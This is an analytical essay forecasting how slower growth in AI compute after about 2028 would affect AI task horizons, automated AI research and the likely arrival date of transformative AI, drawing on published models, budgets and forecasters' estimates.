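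growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. The 1 in the brackets is the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β is the indirect effect of better algorithms.

Time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. In the model, this is possible only if γ was also constant. The future growth rate of the horizon then equals the future growth rate of compute times the past ratio of the two rates. For OpenAI that ratio was close to one, so the horizon doubled about once for each doubling of R&D compute.

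Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, larger training runs would account for 51% of the growth in horizons and better algorithms for 49%. If algorithms improved at the same rate regardless of how much compute researchers had, halving compute growth would slow the growth in horizons by only about a quarter.

### What the test on Llama and Qwen covers

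Models in the same family share their training methods but differ in size, so A is fixed and only C varies. If γ is constant, a plot of log horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for every family.

Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, but they also ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single shared slope gave an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

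The line flattened somewhat for the largest models. One possible reason is that Meta trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute needed to reach the same prediction error. This raised the R² to 0.949.

Some flattening remained. A curve in which extra compute brings gradually smaller gains fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. If that curve is right, a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI that can do week-long tasks by seven years relative to the trend, instead of two.

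The test supports the first equation but provides no evidence about the second. All 30 data points are consistent with the view that algorithms depend mainly on clever researchers. Both families date from 2024 and come from companies that publish their models, so they may not represent later models with long reasoning training.

### The forecast, and what has happened since

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 spending plan, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute growth stayed on trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. It is longer because AI reaches 80% reliability later, so more of the progress towards it happens after compute growth slows.

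Horizons have grown faster than this model would have predicted. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a range of four to seven months. Doubling every seven months multiplies horizons by 3.3 in a year, doubling every four months by 8, and doubling every three months by 16.

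Growth in R&D compute didn't speed up to match. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's 2024 compute spending at about $6 billion, including $1.8 billion for inference, so about 70% went to R&D. Applying that share to the 384,000 H100e OpenAI had at the end of 2024 gives about 270,000 for R&D. A year later it had around 900,000 for R&D, or 3.3 times as many. That is almost exactly the old trend, but under the model, R&D compute would have to grow 8-fold or more to explain the faster growth in horizons.

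Since 2024, each doubling of R&D compute has coincided with roughly two doublings of the horizon. One plausible explanation is reasoning training, which was a new and very productive way to use compute, though the gain from it could be one-time. AI systems may also have begun to speed up research.

Part of the acceleration could come from the measurement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's 228 tasks and finds that human completion time predicts difficulty well overall, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a model's measured time horizon could rise or fall faster than its ability changes. This can't easily explain fast growth at horizons of several hours.

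The model's constant ratio therefore looks wrong, at least for now. Progress could still depend on compute as it does in the model, but with a larger multiplier.

### The delay under OpenAI's larger budget

OpenAI's plans have also grown. In September 2025, reports of its computing costs up to 2030 ranged from $150 billion (Fortune, 2025) to $350 billion (the headline of the article that Whitfill and colleagues used). By early 2026 the figure was about $600 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. The Decoder reports that training alone would cost $32 billion in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027 and nearly $440 billion in total through 2030.

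The table shows the delay recalculated with these figures. The calculation treats all R&D compute as the training budget, starts from the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2025, and assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. It keeps the old assumption that the horizon doubles each time compute doubles, and assumes that compute keeps growing at its final rate after 2030.

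| R&D compute | Growth per year by 2030 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | A milestone due in mid-2031 on trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past trend continues | 3.3 times | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Plan of early 2026, steady growth after 2027 | 1.8 times | late 2030 | late 2034 |
| Same plan, with $121 billion spent in 2028 | 1.4 times | late 2031 | late 2038 |
| Same plan, total raised by 43% | 2.2 times | start of 2030 | late 2032 |

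The larger budget cuts the delay for month-long tasks from four years to between six months and a little over two years. The delays for later milestones are still long, because OpenAI hasn't planned for fast growth after 2030.

The $121 billion in the third row is weakly sourced, since it comes from Smith's *OpenAI Forecasts $121B in AI Hardware Costs for 2028*, an AI-generated article that relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. If the figure is right and part of the same budget, about $220 billion remains for 2029 and 2030 together, so R&D spending would stop growing after 2028. The last row assumes that training's share stayed the same when OpenAI raised its total from $600 billion to $856 billion, and that the extra money comes after 2027.

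These dates are probably too late if the faster relationship since 2024 holds. If the horizon doubles twice each time compute doubles, horizons would still grow by a factor of 3.4 a year when R&D compute grows by a factor of 1.8. That slowdown would only return progress to its 2019 to 2025 pace. If compute grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, horizons would double about once a year.

### Researchers as an input

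Progress in algorithms also depends on researchers, and companies could keep hiring them when compute growth slows. To account for this, Whitfill and colleagues added researchers to the second equation, giving them a weight of 0.67 and experimental compute a weight of 0.33. Halving compute growth then reduced horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

In that calculation, OpenAI's staff grows 1.6 times a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites newer estimates of 2 to 3 times a year. If staff kept growing 2.5 times a year while compute growth fell from four times a year to two, the same formula gives a 38% reduction. A company short of money for chips would probably also hire fewer people, so the true reduction should be closer to 50%.

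*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models agreements to restrain AI development, assumes a much looser link. Its equation for the period after AI can do most machine-learning engineering is:

pace of progress = research productivity × (research compute)^0.5

In this model, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of AI progress. More importantly, the pace depends on how much compute a company has, whereas for Whitfill and colleagues it depends on how fast compute is growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would keep advancing, and would even speed up, because research productivity rises tenfold as AI improves. The exponent of 0.5 is an assumption, so the model shows what a looser link between compute and progress would mean, but isn't evidence for one.

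### Whether automated research could continue without more chips

If AI systems did AI research themselves, better software would provide more researchers without new chips. AI progress could then speed itself up while compute stayed fixed, a scenario called a software-only intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI's total cognitive work is growing more than 500 times faster than people's. Much of this growth comes from software. They estimate that better training algorithms provide a threefold gain each year and that improvements made after the main training run provide another threefold gain, compared with 4.5-fold growth in training compute.

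Even a fast-growing number of researchers could end up waiting for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments. They estimated an elasticity of substitution from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually stops progress however many researchers there are.

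The estimate was 2.58 using raw research compute, and about zero using the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could run. The dispute therefore depends on whether research ideas must be tested near full scale. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, a fixed stock of chips could support a lot of progress.

The data can't settle this, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. An Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, instead has 90% of R&D compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect the results, but if the ratio changed over the decade, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

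Two papers from autumn 2026 use newer evidence. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per chip. Both have to rise quickly. If AI can't do some necessary tasks, research can go only as fast as people do them. If AI can do more tasks but needs as many chips for each, the same chips have to be divided among more tasks.

He expresses each as a return to research, which must exceed 1 for progress to sustain itself. He estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) for output per chip. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model covers only the chips that run AI researchers. Including shortages of compute for experiments and training would presumably lower the 49%.

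Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Gaining one ECI point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They assume that increasing research effort by a given percentage eventually raises efficiency by the same percentage. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for the loop to sustain itself.

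One estimate puts the actual gain at 9% per point. It is based on reports from Anthropic staff in early 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. The effect was close to zero in February 2025, and models had gained 16 points since then, so a fourfold gain works out to 9% per point. The staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably further below the threshold, though it has been rising.

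OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Another formula in the same paper suggests that this kind of inference would have to take at least half of all R&D spending to reach the threshold. That figure is rough because the formula relies on a 2023 estimate of how model quality trades off against the number of copies.

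A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With the loop at 9% and the threshold at 15%, each improvement in algorithms leads to a further one about 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times as large, and so on, which adds up to about 2.5 times the original improvement. This could partly explain why horizons have recently grown more with each doubling of compute. Only a loop above the threshold could keep accelerating without growth in compute and staff, so progress below it would still slow when that growth slowed.

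Some algorithms may work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms for the main training run improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme case, automated researchers with fixed compute would invent methods that they had too few chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected more compute, and would otherwise have looked for different ones.

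On current evidence, automated research seems more likely to weaken the effect of a compute slowdown around 2029 than to remove it. That evidence is changing fast, so this assessment could look wrong within a year or two.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

A slowdown in compute growth would take time to affect new models. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expects that if compute growth falls sharply by 2029, progress will not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032. Companies need time to learn how to use much larger training systems, and researchers can keep finding improvements with the chips they have before returns diminish.

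The same commenter guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff today, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. This guess is compatible with the equation for algorithms above. In that equation, if experimental compute is frozen, the growth rate of A halves after 1/(β × its current growth rate) years. At the 3.5-fold yearly progress that Whitfill and colleagues infer from their data, a halving time of two to three years corresponds to a β of about 0.26 to 0.4.

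Whitfill and colleagues leave this delay out of their forecast because they expect algorithms to adjust within months while compute is growing fast. If it were included, the slowdown in horizons would start around 2030 or 2031 instead of 2028. This would have little effect on milestones due before then.

### Too little text for the largest models

AI progress could slow by more than compute growth does because of other constraints. The best-documented is a shortage of training text. Developers have made models cheaper by making them sparse, so that only some of a model's parameters are active for each token. Sparse models learn more from a given amount of computation, but they need more text to do so.

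At recent scales, training an ordinary model uses compute most efficiently with about 40 tokens of text per parameter. A model that uses 1/8 of its parameters for each token needs about 120 tokens per active parameter, and one that uses 1/32 needs about 240. The computation for a training run is roughly 6 × active parameters × tokens, so these ratios determine how much text a run of a given size needs.

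Nesov assumes that about 200 trillion tokens of distinct data exist, perhaps half of them text. His estimates for a leading company's largest model are:

| Model of | Training compute | Tokens it would ideally use | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 160 trillion | none |
| 2028 | 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 900 trillion | 4.5 times |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10^29 FLOP | 3,000 trillion | 15 times |

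Companies can repeat the data and make the model larger than would otherwise be ideal. Nesov splits the shortfall equally between the two, so the 2028 model trains on all the data about twice and the 2031 model about four times. In one experiment, up to five repetitions were nearly as good as new text. But that experiment used less than a trillion tokens, and a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* suspects that much larger collections already repeat the same ideas in different words.

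Nesov estimates that the 2028 model will have about 20 times the effective compute of the 2026 model in this main stage of training. He expects the step from 2028 to 2031 to be about 1.5 times smaller on a logarithmic scale, although it takes a year longer. Effective compute would therefore grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year until 2028 and about 1.9 a year from then to 2031, a 55% reduction in the logarithmic growth rate. Growth in raw training compute slows by only about 40% over the same period. Most of the difference arises because developers gain from greater sparsity before 2028 and have too little data to gain from it again.

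New kinds of data could close part of this gap. In mathematics and programming, a model can make many attempts at a problem, check which ones work and train on the successes. In 2025, Nesov doubted that such training taught models much they couldn't already do with enough attempts. Horizons have grown rapidly since then, which is evidence against that doubt, at least for software. Subjects where answers are hard to check would benefit less.

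### Longer training runs and more inference

A company with slower-growing compute could train each model for longer than the usual three or four months, but only up to a point, because a run that keeps its original chips and methods is out of date by the time it finishes. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, the best length for a run is 1/g years. That is about five months if training systems grow 3.55 times a year and algorithms improve threefold. If training systems grew only 1.4 times a year and algorithms improved 1.7 times, it would be about 14 months.

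Lengthening training runs from 3.5 to 14 months would quadruple the compute used to train each model. That would make up for about one year of growth at the old pace, but the company could do it only once.

Inference could also take compute away from research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, when it had to buy expensive capacity at short notice to meet demand. R&D fell from about 70% of its compute spending to about half. OpenAI plans to reverse this in 2026 by putting $32 billion of its $50 billion in compute spending toward training, but that depends on investors covering its losses.

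If lenders became more cautious, AI companies would probably put customers' needs first, because that revenue pays for existing contracts. If OpenAI's total compute grew by a factor of 1.8 a year for four years while the share used for R&D fell by half, its R&D compute would grow by a factor of only 1.5 a year. Some of the inference would still help research, but it couldn't replace the experiments and training runs the company gave up.

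## What a slowdown would mean for the date of transformative AI

A slowdown would make transformative AI less likely to arrive in any given year, because compute would pass fewer of the levels that might be enough to build it. If compute grew 1.5 times a year instead of 3.5 times, the yearly chance would fall by about two-thirds on the simplest calculation. The evidence better supports the claim that the yearly chance will decline over several years in the early 2030s, and that the total chance by 2035 will still be substantial. It gives less support to the stronger claim, made by some forecasters, that transformative AI will come by about 2030 or else much later.

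### Why fast years carry more of the probability

Nobody knows how much compute transformative AI needs. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, argued that forecasters should therefore spread their uncertainty over multiples of compute instead of over years. He singles out this decade because compute is now passing through those multiples far faster than it did before, or than he expects it to later. He had previously thought it was a mistake to single out this decade, since people easily convince themselves that they live at a special time.

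He measured growth in tenfold increases in effective compute, which also counts better algorithms. He estimated about five such increases in four years and over ten during the 2020s. Moore's law, the long-run trend of improvement in computer chips, brought only 1 to 1.5 tenfold increases a decade at its best.

Much of the current pace comes from changes that can happen only once. AI developers once considered $1 million a lot to spend on a model. Aschenbrenner expected computing clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion by 2030, after which he thought spending could grow little faster than the economy. Chip designers have already switched from general-purpose processors to specialised ones that calculate with fewer digits. Once most of the best scientists and engineers work on AI, the field can't keep multiplying its researchers.

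He thinks the single most likely year for transformative AI is late in this decade, but he accepts that people can disagree about the median. Someone who thinks the threshold for transformative AI is very high can agree with him and still put most of the probability after the slowdown.

Todd made a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025). He expected the chance of AGI arriving in a given year to peak around 2027 and fall perhaps tenfold by the mid-2030s. His growth rates imply a smaller drop. If compute and algorithms each went from tripling every year to growing by 50% a year, the yearly chance would fall by a factor of about 2.7. A tenfold drop also requires believing that the threshold for AGI is probably either close to today's level or very far away.

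Todd also calculated that at the slower rate, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. That is right only if the combined growth from compute and algorithms is 50% a year. If each grows by 50% a year, the leap would take about seven years.

Nesov's version includes a delay between growth in compute and AGI. He thinks AGI will most likely come from unforeseen breakthroughs or from abilities that appear unexpectedly as models get larger. More compute makes both possible, but some breakthroughs would then need years of human thought, so fast growth in one year raises the chance of AGI over the next few years.

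### A worked example

Suppose transformative AI needs somewhere between 1 and 1 million times the compute of the largest training run at the end of 2026. That range contains six tenfold steps. If the threshold is equally likely to be in each of them, then:

chance per year = log₁₀(yearly growth) ÷ number of tenfold steps

Growth by a factor of 3.5 a year covers 0.54 of a tenfold step. Dividing that by 6 gives about 9 percentage points a year. Growth by a factor of 1.5 covers 0.18 of a step, which gives about 3 points a year.

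The next table applies this to three ranges, assuming compute grows by a factor of 3.5 a year from 2027 to 2029 and 1.5 a year after that.

| Most compute it could need, relative to 2026 | Chance per year, 2027–2029 | Chance per year from 2030 | Total by end of 2029 | Total by end of 2035 | Total by end of 2035 with no slowdown | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 times | 18% | 6% | 54% | 90% | 100% | Late 2029 |
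| 1 million times | 9% | 3% | 27% | 45% | 82% | Late 2037 |
| 1 trillion times | 4.5% | 1.5% | 14% | 22% | 41% | Late 2054 |

The slowdown cuts the yearly chance by a factor of 3.1 in every row, because the width of the range cancels out. But the width strongly affects the date. With the narrowest range, the slowdown hardly matters, since compute passes most of the possible thresholds before growth slows. With the widest range, the years of fast growth are individually the most likely, but together they account for only 14% of the probability.

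"By 2030 or much later" is the best summary for someone who doesn't know which range is right. Giving the three rows equal weight puts about a third of the probability before 2030, a fifth on 2030 to 2035 and nearly half after 2035.

Treating every step as equally likely is a judgement. Someone impressed by current AI has reason to put more weight on the first step or two, which would raise the estimated chance of transformative AI before the slowdown.

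The threshold probably also depends on algorithms. The next table uses a range of ten orders of magnitude of effective compute and assumes that algorithms have been tripling the effect of each FLOP every year. The first row has no slowdown. In the other rows, compute growth slows to 1.5 times a year from 2030.

| Algorithmic progress from 2030 | Effective compute grows per year | Chance per year from 2030 | Total by end of 2035 |
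| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times a year, with no compute slowdown | 10.5 times | 10% | 92% |
| 3 times a year | 4.5 times | 6.5% | 70% |
| 1.4 times a year | 2.1 times | 3.3% | 50% |
| 7 times a year | 10.5 times | 10% | 92% |

The second row applies if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. The third follows the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth. In the last row, automated research speeds up algorithmic progress enough to cancel the slowdown. For that, algorithms would have to improve sevenfold a year instead of threefold, reaching each tenfold gain about 1.8 times as fast.

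### Reasons the chance might not fall so much

Transformative AI could require an idea that no one has had yet. People learn from far less text than AI models do, so much better learning methods must be possible. But as Nesov said in the comments on *Slowdown After 2028*, nothing guarantees that anyone will discover them by 2027, 2035 or any other date.

Todd's updated 80,000 Hours article, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, says that advances as fundamental as deep learning or the transformer have occurred about once a decade. If transformative AI needs one more such advance, and these advances arrive at random at that rate, the chance of getting it in any given year is a little under 10%, whether or not growth in compute slows.

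A constant rate is hard to defend, though, because researchers find and test ideas by running experiments. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* notes that in fields as different as chess programs and mathematical optimisation, better algorithms have contributed about as much to progress as better hardware. Epoch AI tentatively explains this by suggesting that faster hardware lets researchers test more ideas, or makes it practical to use ideas that fail at small scale. If algorithms came from theoretical insight alone, the similar contributions would be a strange coincidence.

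If ideas come from experiments, researchers with a large stock of chips will keep finding them after growth slows. When research compute has been growing 3.5 times a year, researchers could rerun every past experiment on their current chips in less than ten months. So even in the first year of slow growth, they would run more experiments than in all previous years combined.

If the threshold depends on this running total and lies somewhere within a range of six orders of magnitude, the yearly chance of reaching it falls from 9% to about 7% in the first slow year, 5% in the second and 4% in the third, and later approaches 3%. This gradual decline seems more realistic than a sudden drop at the start of 2030, and it fits other researchers' expectation that AI progress would slow a few years after compute growth does.

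In a more extreme version, the yearly chance depends on the current stock of compute. If it rises with the square root of research compute, a 2% chance in 2026 becomes about 13% in 2029 and 16% in 2030, and keeps rising. The most likely years would then come after the slowdown. But this assumes that new ideas don't get harder to find, and 80,000 Hours argues that they do. In Todd's view, the research workforce has to keep growing exponentially just to hold the rate of progress constant. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025.

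AI may already be close to automating AI research, in which case the slowdown would come too late to matter much. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, according to 80,000 Hours. If the current trend continues, programmers would be 20 times as productive in 2028. The group's modelling suggests that this would be enough for AI progress to start speeding up noticeably.

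But that trend covers only programming, and researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results. If programming is half the work, doing it 20 times faster doesn't quite double a researcher's output. The evidence that automated research can't yet sustain its own acceleration also counts against relying on this, although the feedback has been getting stronger.

Deploying a capable enough system would take years after a company had trained it. Most jobs involve long projects, work with colleagues and a lot of background knowledge, and robots lag behind software. In one of Todd's scenarios, companies automate programming in the early 2030s and a slower transition then takes another 3 to 10 years.

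If a sufficiently capable system appeared in 2029 and the transition took three to ten years, AI would transform the economy sometime between 2032 and 2039. Slow growth in compute could lengthen the transition, because millions of AI workers would need chips to run on. "By 2030 or much later" therefore describes when AI might automate research better than it describes when AI might transform the economy.

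### How forecasters treat compute

The AI Futures Project uses compute as a direct input to its forecasts. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of its model uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, then projects when a company will have that much.

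Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A 2028 median falls before most of the expected slowdown, so slower growth in the 2030s would barely change it.

The slowdown affects the late dates in the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than the early ones. Compute and staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about the threshold covers more time. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at 3.5-fold growth a year and 5.7 years at 1.5-fold growth. When a reader asked whether its forecasts would become more certain over time, the group replied that they might become less certain if progress disappointed.

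The group expects a gradual slowdown. A forecast by the Europe 2031 project builds on Dean's work for the group and uses the group's newer, unpublished estimates. In this forecast, growth in the world's AI compute falls from 3.4 times a year in the past to about 2.2 times now and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of EUV lithography. The project appears to measure compute in gigawatts. If so, better chips would make computing power grow somewhat faster than these figures.

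Todd reaches a similar rate in his October 2026 update. He thinks chip production might grow by only 20% a year from 2029 and chip efficiency by 30%, so compute would multiply by a little over 1.5 each year. In 2025 he had two scenarios and gave them roughly equal odds. He now has three, and gives 40% to transformative systems arriving within the next few years, 30% to a middle scenario in which they arrive before 2036, and 30% to everything else.

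If the first scenario runs to the end of 2029, these figures work out to about 13 percentage points a year before the slowdown and 5 points a year after it. That is a drop by a factor of about 2.7, close to the one in the worked example. Todd says his numbers can easily move by 25 points depending on the day, so the match is partly luck.

Nesov assigns about 10 percentage points of probability to AGI arriving in each year from 2027 to 2032, notably less to each year from then until 2038, and less again to each year after that. He keeps the probability high for about three years after he expects compute growth to slow, because he thinks researchers will still be making the easier discoveries that the new compute makes possible.

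Epoch AI's forecasts use different milestones. *AI 2030* argues that current growth in compute, investment and power can feasibly continue until 2030, and that a change in investor sentiment is one of the more credible threats to it. In *AI in 2040*, researchers discuss whether fivefold yearly growth in compute will last and suggest that the economy could be growing by 10% a year by 2035, about three times the recent world average. One of them remarks that economists will consider this extremely high and AI researchers will consider it extremely low. A forecast of economic growth can't be converted directly into a date for AGI.

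| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Compute assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's whole job | On course for 2027; likeliest year late this decade | Five tenfold steps of effective compute in four years, far slower after the early 2030s |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, as of the first update | Gradual slowdown |
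| 80,000 Hours, 2026 | AI that can have transformative effects | 70% before 2036 | About 3 times a year until 2028, then perhaps 1.5 times |
| Nesov, 2026 | AGI, or AI that improves itself | Median 2032–2033 | 2 to 4 times a year until 2029, then slower |
| Epoch AI, framework | Transformative AI | 47% before 2043 | Compute is the main driver of progress |

These dates conflict less than they seem to because they are for different milestones. A company could automate its programming in 2028, build AGI in 2032 and still be years away from transforming the economy.

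80,000 Hours says many experts expect AGI much later than Todd does, but it doesn't give their reasons. An expert might choose 2050 without considering compute, so these dates are poor evidence about the effect of a slowdown. In the sceptical case that Todd finds strongest, AI is weak at long, poorly defined tasks, so companies automate the easier work, revenue stops growing, and investment in compute slows. The slowdown is then mostly a consequence of disappointing AI, although it delays progress further.

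### What to conclude in 2029

Suppose that by the end of 2029 AI hasn't transformed the economy and compute growth has just fallen to 1.5 times a year. Someone who gave equal weight to the three ranges in the worked example should now favour the wider ones, lowering the weight on the narrowest from 33% to 22% and raising the weight on the widest to 42%. They should put the chance of reaching the threshold at 5% in 2030 and 30% by the end of 2035. They should therefore expect a much longer wait than they did in 2026, but they shouldn't conclude that transformative AI is decades away.

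The cause of the slowdown should change those numbers. If investors stopped paying because AI products earned too little, AI was probably further from the threshold than it seemed, and 30% is too high. If revenue was still rising quickly and companies couldn't get enough chips, the slowdown is little evidence of how close AI is to the threshold, and that revenue would help suppliers expand. A slowdown caused by regulation would also be little evidence, since governments might act because AI had become very capable.

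The expected wait for transformative AI would also depend on how much of their own research AI companies had automated by then. If AI systems were doing most of it and algorithms were improving faster than before, slow compute growth would be a weaker reason to expect a long wait. An economy that still looked ordinary would be weak evidence that no capable system existed, because deployment takes years.

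If neither a slowdown nor transformative AI has arrived by the end of 2029, the same person should raise their estimate of the required compute by just as much. But the chance of transformative AI arriving in 2030 would be about 15%, three times as high as after a slowdown, and the chance of it arriving by 2035 would be 62% if growth kept up until then. Limits on chip factories and spending would probably slow growth before 2035, so they should expect the slowdown a few years later and keep the yearly chance high until it comes.
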